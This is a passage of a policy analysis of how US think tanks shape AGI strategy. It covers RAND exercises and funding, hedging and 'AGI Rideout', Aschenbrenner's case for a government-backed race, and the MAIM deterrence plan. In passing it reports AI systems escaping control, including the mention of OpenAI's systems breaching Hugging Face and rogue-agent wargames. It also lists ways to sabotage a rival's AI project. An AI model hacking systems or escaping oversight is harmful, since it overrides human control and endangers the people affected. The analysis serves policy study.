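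Many of the players, however, are not officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the attendance at four sessions on a crisis involving rogue AI agents. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in a single session. Analysts from RAND and other research organizations filled the other 33. One session had no one who had held a senior government post and only one former or current staff member.

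The serving officials who came included political appointees, civil servants and military officers. RAND had invited people from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. But it also invited people who had already shown an interest in AI, so the players may take AGI more seriously than their colleagues do. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* that a later series on AI and biological weapons had 119 participants, including senior officials, across ten sessions.

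Popular writing can reach the top of government directly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, though this does not show that he accepted its argument. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Most of the moves described above were from government to think tanks, which gives the think tanks contacts and a good sense of what a busy official will read. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, has moved in both directions. He worked at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, then led CSET and served in the White House before coming to RAND. Training programs spread ideas more slowly, by preparing people who may later take government jobs. RAND has one for technology policy, which Open Philanthropy has helped fund.

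None of this guarantees the think tanks a place on the government's own bodies. The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force created in October 2026. Its two outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, are David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, neither of whom comes from the programs described here.

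### From proposal to law

No AGI proposal from these think tanks can be shown to have become law. The nearest case is Section 1535, which created the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, but the group that says it "helped shape" both the House and Senate versions, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy organization, not a think tank.

The claim is plausible because the group distinguished between its roles in different provisions. It said only that it had advocated one section on security standards, said it had helped another survive negotiations, and claimed no role in two more. An organization that simply wanted credit would probably have been less careful. Still, no one in Congress has publicly confirmed the claim, and the group did not identify any wording it had supplied.

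The timing allows for other influences too. Senator Mike Rounds sponsored the U.S. Senate bill for an AGI steering committee in July 2025, four months after the subcommittee he chairs heard from Mitre. SCSP had also proposed a steering committee that January. It wanted one in the White House that would launch AGI programs, whereas Congress created one in the Pentagon to study the subject. House and Senate negotiators merged their texts in a compromise released in December, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Rounds and his staff could also have reached the idea on their own.

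Similar caution applies to recommendations that match later or existing policy. CNAS advised Washington in August 2026 to open diplomatic channels with China on AI. But CNAS noted that the two countries' leaders, after meeting in May, had already told their representatives to set up such a channel.

The case that think tanks have influenced policy is stronger for AI in general than for AGI. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. The order did not deal specifically with AGI, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

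### Who pays for the work

RAND as a whole gets most of its revenue from government contracts. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. US federal agencies supplied about $334 million of this, or 71%, while contributions and foundations supplied about $91 million, or 19%.

RAND chooses the AGI center's projects itself, rather than taking commissions from government clients, and pays for them from operating income and philanthropic gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight supporters: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and the Swedish foundation Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several have a long-standing interest in preventing catastrophes caused by AI. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded research on the subject for years. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook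 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advises it on grants.

Four of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND add up to $21.5 million:

- $10.5 million in October 2023, for uses that included technology policy training, RAND's graduate school and a China research center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023).
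- $2.5 million in 2024, for policy training and a research fund.
- $2.5 million in May 2025, for several programs on emerging technology, as listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2025).
- $6 million that Matheny assigned to the technology and security center, where the AGI initiative was based in September 2025. Open Philanthropy classed this gift under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

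Critics argue that donors who fear an AI catastrophe are setting the agenda in Washington, and that more ordinary harms get less attention as a result. Politico's 2023 article linked RAND's part in the executive order to the millions that Open Philanthropy had given RAND that year. RAND replies that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

The reply only partly answers the criticism. A donor can influence research without changing a finding by paying for one question to be studied instead of another, and RAND's statement covers findings and recommendations but not the choice of subject. Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff recommended the gifts because of the subject. RAND also lists Tallinn among the donors of "directed" gifts, which are made for a stated purpose, but it does not disclose the purpose. The designers of the rogue-agent exercise wrote that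 they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" because of its potential size, even though it was unclear how such a risk might appear. These donors usually cite the same reason.

Some evidence also favors RAND. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all four gifts and did not commission particular studies. Only one of Mitre and Predd's five problems is about AI escaping human control, and the exercises also cover economic disruption and a Chinese crash program. The donors may also have been looking for people who already agreed with them, since Open Philanthropy said that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. Philanthropy has very likely made RAND's AGI program larger than government clients alone would have, but there is no evidence that a donor has altered a conclusion.

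Donors worried about catastrophe are among several outside groups with an interest in the subject. The Federation of American Scientists held its Capitol meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which had organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. AI companies also have ties to the think tanks. Richard Fontaine, CNAS's chief executive, sits on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and in August 2025 he joined the company's national security advisory council, as ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Forms Advisory Council* reports. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, a former head of the US nuclear weapons agency, joined the council at the same time, and RAND elected her to its board of trustees in April (RAND 2026). Neither tie shows that Anthropic has influenced any research, but readers should know about them because both organizations advise the government on how to treat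 companies like Anthropic.

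## The case for preparing for many possible outcomes

Several RAND researchers argue that the United States should not commit to a strategy that works only if AGI arrives in one particular way. They would rather hedge by giving up some of the gains in the most likely future to avoid disaster in the others. Similarly, the main finding of the Canadian workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

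### The argument and its premises

The case for hedging rests on four claims:

1. AGI is technically credible.
2. Nobody can reliably say when it will arrive or what it will do to national security.
3. A strategy that fits one future can be dangerous in another.
4. Governments will probably make their biggest decisions about AI in a crisis, and they can write plans for such crises now.

The claim that AGI is technically credible is the easiest to accept because it is much weaker than a forecast. Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", and expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armed forces regardless of when companies cross it. Someone who doubts that AGI is a useful concept can therefore still accept most of the argument.

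Chorev and Predd say nobody can know AI's exact path or precisely how it will change national security, and they advise officials to debate rival strategies "with humility and caution". Forecasts of AGI's arrival range from 2028 to 2050, which supports their view, at least on timing.

A bet on one future usually needs several things to go right, though it might still be the best choice if that future were likely enough. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of RAND's AGI Rideout paper, lists five assumptions behind an all-out American race: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't lash out, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were true. The assumptions are probably not independent, so the real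 figure could be higher, and a race might turn out well even if one of them failed. A strategy of restraint has a similar weakness, because rivals must agree to limits, keep to them and let others check.

Chorev and Predd support the claim about crises with three shocks, from the September 11 attacks to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, that each overturned a president's plans. Joe Biden, for example, had wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd expect some ideas that look infeasible now to look obvious after a crisis. In a crisis, officials tend to choose from existing proposals.

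*You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also urges people who work on AI policy to decide in detail what they would do if AI suddenly became the world's most important issue, as the pandemic did in early 2020. According to the post, some people found such planning very helpful in responding to the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is secondhand and comes from people who had already chosen to plan. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that governments and international bodies agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger a prepared response if crossed, such as reporting an AI-assisted attempt to design a biological weapon.

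Planning for many outcomes relies on invented scenarios, which can mislead. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) warns against using fictional scenarios to predict how AI will affect security. The danger is smaller if planners use many scenarios to look for weaknesses in a plan, without treating any scenario as a forecast. In "America Should Assume the Worst About AI", Chorev and Predd ask leaders only to be ready to adapt, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. The article's title is unhelpful, because a government that assumed the worst would also be betting on one future.

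### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller turned this general argument into a strategy in April 2026. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still retaliate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, which made a disarming surprise attack much harder. Each side then had less reason to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry and want to reduce the similar pressure that a race to AGI could create.

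Their strategy would protect what they call the AI ecosystem. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, this would include hardening and dispersing infrastructure, building in spare capacity and guarding key people. The strategy would also develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. The review describes two proposed bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would help the government spot threats and develop countermeasures quickly.

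An example with invented numbers shows how protection could deter an attack. Suppose a rival thinks attacking American data centers is worth the consequences only if it delays the leading AI program by at least a year. If one site handles most of the work, destroying it might delay the program by two years. If four sites share the work and can take over from one another, destroying one might delay it by only three months. The rival would then need a much larger attack, with a greater risk of failure and retaliation.

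Countermeasures also deter, because a government that expects the United States to find a defense within weeks has less to gain from using a new weapon and less reason to take risks to get it first.

Both kinds of preparation would be useful whichever country reached AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller's priority with Rideout is to prevent a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and leave later leaders with as many options as possible. They say it is not a strategy for winning the race or for restricting the pace of progress. They oppose an all-out race, but they also want to avoid disrupting American technology.

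The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a protected AI program, unlike a missile in a silo, keeps getting more powerful, which is what a frightened rival wants to prevent. *Analytical Evaluation Report* adds that Chinese leaders might see hardened data centers as a sign that the United States was preparing to pull far ahead of its competitors. A rival that thought so might even attack before the protection was complete.

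### Resilience as an advantage over the winner

Rideout treats resilience as a way to avoid disaster. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could also help a country overtake a rival that developed advanced AI first.

Brian Jackson expects AI accidents to become routine because AI agents act fast and often work inside complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part quickly spreads to others. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in such systems. Jackson also cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

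Jackson describes the sprint to develop advanced AI as leading into a marathon, in which countries accumulate the technology's benefits minus the costs of the harm it does. He sketches a case in which the runner-up in the sprint starts the marathon late but eventually overtakes the winner because its costs from such harm are 5% lower.

Jackson's curves are only illustrative, but made-up figures show what the result depends on. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the winner of the sprint starts getting them three years before the runner-up.

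| Winner's yearly costs from AI harms | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 540 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 7 years |
| 102 | -2 | 3.1 | Already ahead when it starts |

A 5% edge makes almost no difference when AI does little harm, but it becomes decisive as the harm approaches the size of the benefit. Jackson acknowledges that incidents so far have done relatively little damage, so the present situation is closest to the first row.

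The example also assumes that the winner's benefits never grow. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how an early lead could widen, because using AI generates data that improves it and the profits pay for more computing infrastructure. If this raised those benefits by 5% in the middle row, from 100 to 105, the winner's net benefit would be 15 a year and the runner-up would never catch up.

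Jackson replies that the winner may not be able to keep the technology to itself for long, and that later adopters could learn from the winner's mistakes without paying its development costs. That is possible, but resilience would then be only one of several things the runner-up would need.

His better argument for resilience, which does not depend on the race, is that most of the measures work without anyone knowing who or what is responsible. A power company that can run its grid by hand is better off whether a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning AI agent caused the damage, and in the first days of an AI emergency officials may not know which.

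### No-regret measures, and a test of two

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) studies six possible strategies and ends with a set of "no-regret" steps. "Low-regret", the term used in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is more accurate because every measure has some downside.

The table lists the main candidates. The last two are the core of Rideout, and the rest come from Jackson, who says many of his measures would also protect against dangers unrelated to AI.

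| Measure | Who would act | Value without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger cybersecurity for power, water and communications | Infrastructure operators | Protects against ordinary hackers |
| Manual or older systems that work if AI fails | Infrastructure operators and emergency services | Helps after storms and software failures |
| Better preparation for epidemics | National government | Helps against natural diseases |
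| Limits on AI agents' access and speed, and a way to stop them | Companies using AI | Prevents costly mistakes by today's agents |
| Ability to shut down one customer's AI without closing the data center | Data center operators | Contains ordinary malfunctions |
| Emergency exercises, and a check on who may disconnect a data center | State and local governments | Useful in some other emergencies |
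| A public channel for reporting AI misbehavior | National government | Helps to find fraud and faulty products |
| Insurance and liability rules, and help for displaced workers | National government | Useful if weaker AI causes losses |
| Hardened and dispersed AI infrastructure | AI companies and the government | Some protection from storms and sabotage |
| Rapid development of countermeasures to new weapons | Department of Defense | Useful against any well-armed rival |

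The papers give no cost figures for these measures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose AGI does not arrive before 2040, and keeping manual controls and trained staff for essential services costs $2 billion a year. Suppose also that storms, faulty software or hackers cause a $50 billion outage about once every ten years, and that the manual systems would halve the damage. They would save an average of $2.5 billion a year, more than they cost.

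Manual fallbacks therefore pass the test if such outages happen at least once every twelve and a half years. Such outages are a danger even without AGI, and Jackson points to the CrowdStrike incident, in which one company's error spread through its customers and caused widespread disruption. He concedes that fallbacks are less efficient and cost money to maintain, so the case for them is good in hospitals and power grids but much weaker for duplicating every automated system.

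Hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure does worse. Jackson puts American investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the total were $400 billion and protection added 5%, it would cost an extra $20 billion a year, or $260 billion from 2027 through 2039. Companies already have good reasons to protect against storms and power failures, so the extra money would mainly buy protection against an attack by a foreign state, which would have less reason to attack if AGI were far off. Much of the equipment protected in 2027 would also be obsolete by 2040.

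On these figures, the full program is not a no-regret measure unless a rival wrongly believes that AGI is close. A cheaper version could be one. Companies could spread out new sites where this costs little, and the government could plan expensive hardening but pay for it only if the danger grew.

### Whether hedging avoids the hard choice

One objection is that hedging lets officials put off the choice between racing and restraint. Companies are already moving fast, so a government that neither speeds them up nor slows them down has in practice accepted their pace. Preparations such as backup systems for the power grid also do not help much with decisions that can't wait, such as whether to sell advanced chips to China or whether to let a company train a model that might escape its control.

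Predd and colleagues try to move the debate beyond the choice between racing and restraint by identifying two conditions that humanity must meet to benefit from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their own affairs, and security arrangements must keep competing powers stable enough for anyone to build such a society. Both sides could accept these conditions and use them to judge proposals such as export controls. But they could still disagree about how fast to develop AI, because each side thinks its own approach is the safer way to meet the conditions.

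A better answer to the objection is that resilience can make restraint less risky. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from the game described earlier, in which each country gained more by sabotaging the other. If both countries were resilient, one-sided sabotage might bring the attacker only 2.5 instead of 4 and leave the victim with 1.5 instead of 0. With the other payoffs unchanged, each country would then do better by holding back, getting 3 instead of 2.5 if the other also held back, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other attacked.

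The result depends on both countries being resilient. If only the United States were, it would still gain 4 by sabotaging China, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to fear that. American officials would therefore have to welcome better protection for Chinese AI, which is awkward for them. Some Cold War strategists came to a similar view of Soviet missiles that could survive an attack.

### Whether resilience could keep up

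*Analytical Evaluation Report* raises a more serious objection, which is that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. If a rival's AI produced new weapons every week and American countermeasures took months, enduring the transition might only postpone defeat.

Some protections would still work. A manual valve does not become easier to hack as the attacker's software improves, and stockpiled medical equipment is useful however fast a new disease appears. Countermeasures are more vulnerable, because defenders would probably need AI almost as good as the attacker's to develop them in time. Rideout therefore depends on the United States staying close to the AI frontier, even though it is not a strategy for winning the race.

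The review also sees a contradiction in the plan for an intelligence center, questioning how governments that cannot tell when a rival is close to AGI could identify dangerous new uses of AI early enough to respond. However, the two tasks require different levels of certainty. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Such intelligence could still be good enough for deciding which defenses to build first, since a false alarm would only waste money.

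Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme futures, so his case for resilience does not cover a very fast transition. The case for hedging is most convincing if AI's effects build over several years. If the transition took only weeks, the country would have to rely almost entirely on protections already in place, because rebuilding manual controls or training people to use them can take years.

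## The case for getting there first with government backing

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to endure AGI's arrival even if a rival gets it first. Other analysts doubt that any country could, and conclude that the United States has to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for this in *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay he self-published in June 2024. He now runs an AI investment fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion, so he has a financial interest in the boom he predicted.

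### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts with a forecast of AI progress in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness. He measures progress by "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. Computing power and efficiency had each been growing about threefold a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He expects a 100,000-fold increase by the end of 2027, which requires companies to spend $100 billion or more on a single cluster of chips.

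He compares GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He argues that another jump of that size could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. One large uncertainty he acknowledges is that companies were running out of internet text to train on.

Such a model could then speed up AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that a leading company that had employed a few hundred researchers could run the equivalent of 100 million. He assumes that algorithms would improve only ten times as fast, because these researchers would share a limited supply of computers for experiments. Ten years of progress in one year would still be another 100,000-fold gain. He thinks parts of the job that are hard to automate might delay this by a couple of years. He also includes an objection from a friend, James Bradbury,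 who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers add so little to the companies' progress now if extra research labor is so valuable.

If AI improved that quickly, a short lead could become a large one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or perhaps even months, could be as decisive.

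A rival could erase the lead by theft. A trained model is a file that a spy can copy, and an engineer could explain the main ideas behind it in an hour-long call. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimates that American algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. China could then build the computing capacity it still needed, since it added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can vet researchers thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers like military bases.

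He therefore expects a government AGI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In *IV. The Project*, he imagines the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily and working with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, while Congress provides trillions of dollars. He doesn't want a chief executive to have sole command of what could be the most powerful weapon in the world. But his main claim is a prediction that the government will step in once officials understand what the companies are building, and he thinks it would do better to start early.

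### His dates against events

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the essay's predictions against events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained some support or stayed on schedule. This grouping is generous, because a prediction that is on schedule can still fail. Most of the political predictions had not come true, and the United States had loosened its export controls, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. AFP later reported that Trump had named his national intelligence chief to lead a new White House role on AI (*Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

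| Prediction | Expected date | Situation in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | By June 2026 | Public evidence cannot settle it |
| AI gives a frightening demonstration, such as hacking critical systems on its own | Around 2026–27 | OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face in July |
| Washington takes fright and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026–27 | Washington is more worried, but voters are pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI |
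| Companies merge into a government project | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merger; companies have promised to police themselves |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | By the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner was right that AI would frighten Washington, but so far Washington has not responded as he expected. President Trump also invokes competition with China, but he has resisted tighter regulation on the grounds that a slowdown could help Chinese companies. Belief in a race with China can therefore justify leaving American companies alone as easily as putting them under government direction.

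### The argument in Washington

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took up the idea five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, its November 2024 annual report made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for defense orders.

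The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive domains and outdoes the sharpest human minds at every task. AI would meet this definition only very late in its development. The news report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* adds that the Commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy.

The commission's evidence was general. *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* (The Decoder) quotes the commission's finding that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) describes the commission's concerns about American dependence on Chinese parts and threats to US military superiority. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told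 Reuters that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts. None of this shows that China had an AGI program.

Congress did not fund the program. The nearest thing it created, 13 months later, was the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which does not build AI.

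The White House was more receptive to the idea of being first. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took charge of its new Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". According to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, he added that being second would increase risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would make them easier to address. Clayton did not say what the United States should be first to do. The administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so his statement supports a lead over China but does not commit him to a date for AGI or to a government project.

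To make the full case, supporters of government backing have to show that a race exists, that China is competing in it, that a lead is worth having, and that government help would extend that lead.

### Whether a race exists

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *Situational Awareness* helps create the race it claims to describe. If American officials treat AGI as a weapon they must get before anyone else, Chinese officials will reasonably do the same, and both will find it harder to see AGI as a danger to all of humanity. Fear of China getting AGI first has already become a key rationale for American limits on chip exports, according to a newsletter post copied on the website Personal Learnings.

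Aschenbrenner replies that China would notice what AI can do even if nobody wrote essays about it. He expects visible advances, soaring revenues and trillion-dollar data centers to alert Beijing as well as Washington. This is plausible, but it explains only why Chinese leaders would take AI seriously. Whether they would also see themselves in a race for a decisive weapon might well depend on what Americans said and did.

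The case for racing to AGI also depends on AGI being achievable soon. Trent Kannegieter argued in Lawfare, a national security publication, that the 2027 date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny (Kannegieter (2024), *AI Timelines and National Security*). By late 2026 the technical forecast looked more accurate than he had feared, but no model had yet taken over an AI researcher's whole job, which was Aschenbrenner's test. A delay of a few years would not end the competition, but it would weaken the case for an emergency program now.

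### Whether China is racing to AGI

Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it was not yet fully convinced of AGI's importance. He predicted that it would be, but did not claim that China was already racing in 2024.

Official Chinese policy since then has focused mostly on using AI. China's 2017 development plan mentioned AGI once, in passing, according to the post on Personal Learnings. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre, describes the State Council's "AI Plus" directive of August 2025 as a guide to adopting AI across the economy. *Des « fondations numériques » à « l'IA partout »* (2026), from the East Asian Institute, reports that the recommendations for the next five-year plan also endorse AI Plus, which aims to put AI into every sector.

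Chinese companies are following the same path. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the China scholar Kyle Chan describes AI agents in shopping apps and smartphones, robotaxis spreading abroad and factories preparing to make humanoid robots by the thousands. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Chan thinks China is competing on efficiency, adoption and physical machines while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing AGI. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute calls the Chinese strategy "diffusion-forward" and says China values the best models mainly for what industry can do with them.

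The main argument on the other side comes from Johnson (2025), who argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that Beijing is pursuing AGI and wide adoption together. The paper was published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that follows Chinese policy closely. The evidence includes the release of the DeepSeek R1 model and a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu's speech is good evidence about Alibaba but weaker evidence about the government, since chief executives have commercial reasons to talk this way.

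Johnson is right, however, that a country does not have to choose between adopting AI and racing to AGI. The East Asian Institute lists domestic chip design, data centers and a national computing network among the foundations of China's AI sector, and all of these would be useful in a race. If China favors adoption only because it lacks advanced chips, Beijing could change course once it had enough of them. American Affairs, a policy journal, suggests that Beijing may instead sincerely prefer adoption, which would make a sudden switch less likely.

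Public evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI, some of its companies want to build AGI, and its government cares most about adoption, which fits CNAS's reading of Beijing's priorities. China could also have a secret program. Aschenbrenner points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the Vice President. But the possibility of an undetected program cannot on its own justify an American crash program.

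### Whether the lead matters

The case for getting there first depends partly on whether the first AGI would bring a decisive military advantage, which is the most disputed claim in the argument. Aschenbrenner also argues that a country far ahead would have time to be careful, which is a reason to want a lead even if it would not win a war.

He suggests that developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that they can still control their systems. If the United States were two years ahead, it would still lead by 18 months after the pause. If it were two months ahead, it would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause. He doubts that a treaty could solve this, because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it.

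A lead gives a country time to pause AI development without being overtaken, but does not guarantee that it will pause. American companies also compete with each other, and whoever leads might use the advantage to get further ahead. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger, which is partly why he wants a single project.

China's response is a harder problem. Aschenbrenner would offer Beijing a deal once an American victory was certain, including a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. But he also expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike before any country has a lasting lead, and Chinese leaders would have to trust a promise they could not enforce later.

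### Whether government help would lengthen the lead

The case for government help is most convincing on security. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that no leading company's practices meet Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It says companies will probably not meet it before AI automates much of AI research. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, argues that secure data centers take years to build while AI advances in months, so a government that waited for proof of theft would act too late.

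Critics say strict security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replies that progress at 90% of full speed is better than a lead that China can steal. A 10% slowdown would mean about 1.2 months less progress a year. With a 12-month lead that a theft would erase entirely, the precautions would be worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points. With a seven-month lead, the estimate the NonZero Newsletter cites, they would have to cut it by more than 17 points. Strict security therefore becomes harder to justify as the lead shrinks, unless the government also speeds up research in other ways.

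A government project would still have weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centers depend on Chinese-made components, many of which China could compromise. A government project would start with the same suppliers. Officials might also manage research badly. Aschenbrenner recalls that the government at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his atomic research, and he expects officials to be late and clumsy again. He still prefers a government project to leaving superintelligence to startups.

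His argument about theft is a better case for a narrower policy than for merging the companies. Intelligence agencies could help private companies vet staff, test defenses and protect data centers. The Institute for Security and Technology's task force is working on one such plan, which would let American companies reach Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. This approach would also waste less than a government takeover if AGI came late or China turned out not to be racing.

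## The case for deterrence and agreed limits

Aschenbrenner thinks the main danger is losing the race, but other analysts think it is the race itself, and they want rival governments to restrain each other through threats or agreements. The best-known plan of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

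Schmidt also chairs SCSP, which in January 2025 recommended "moonshots" modeled on the Manhattan Project. The paper he co-wrote two months later opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarizes the earlier paper's reasoning that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

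### How the threat of sabotage could deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that rivals would have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, because a state that controlled it could threaten the survival of every other state, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone, including itself.

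To deter a rival's AI project, a state would first have to detect it. Training the largest models takes data centers full of specialized chips, which need a lot of power and cooling, and a large staff whose communications a foreign intelligence service can try to intercept. The most alarming discovery would be that a developer had handed AI research over to AI systems that were improving their own successors. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this an "intelligence recursion" and treats it as a likely route to superintelligence.

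A government that found such a project could respond in steps:

1. It spies on the developer to learn how far the project has got.
2. It covertly sabotages the work, for example by corrupting training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer might blame a bug.
3. It openly attacks the data center's computers, power or cooling through cyberspace.
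4. It destroys the data center with missiles or bombs.

If each government expects its rivals to wreck any bid for sole control, it has little to gain from making one. Each could continue to develop AI at a pace the others tolerate. The paper proposes that governments explain to each other in advance how they would escalate, so that none mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centers far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and allowing some inspection.

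IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the argument to three premises: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will therefore act to prevent this, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. These premises lead to the prediction that the United States won't develop superintelligence alone. IAPS separates this prediction from the recommendation that both countries should advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation reckless.

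### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

MAIM is one of the paper's three parts, and it applies only to states with enough power to threaten each other. The second part, nonproliferation, is about terrorists and other actors whom threats might not deter. The paper compares advanced AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Governments would track where the chips go, developers would guard model weights against theft, and the models would have safeguards against helping to make weapons.

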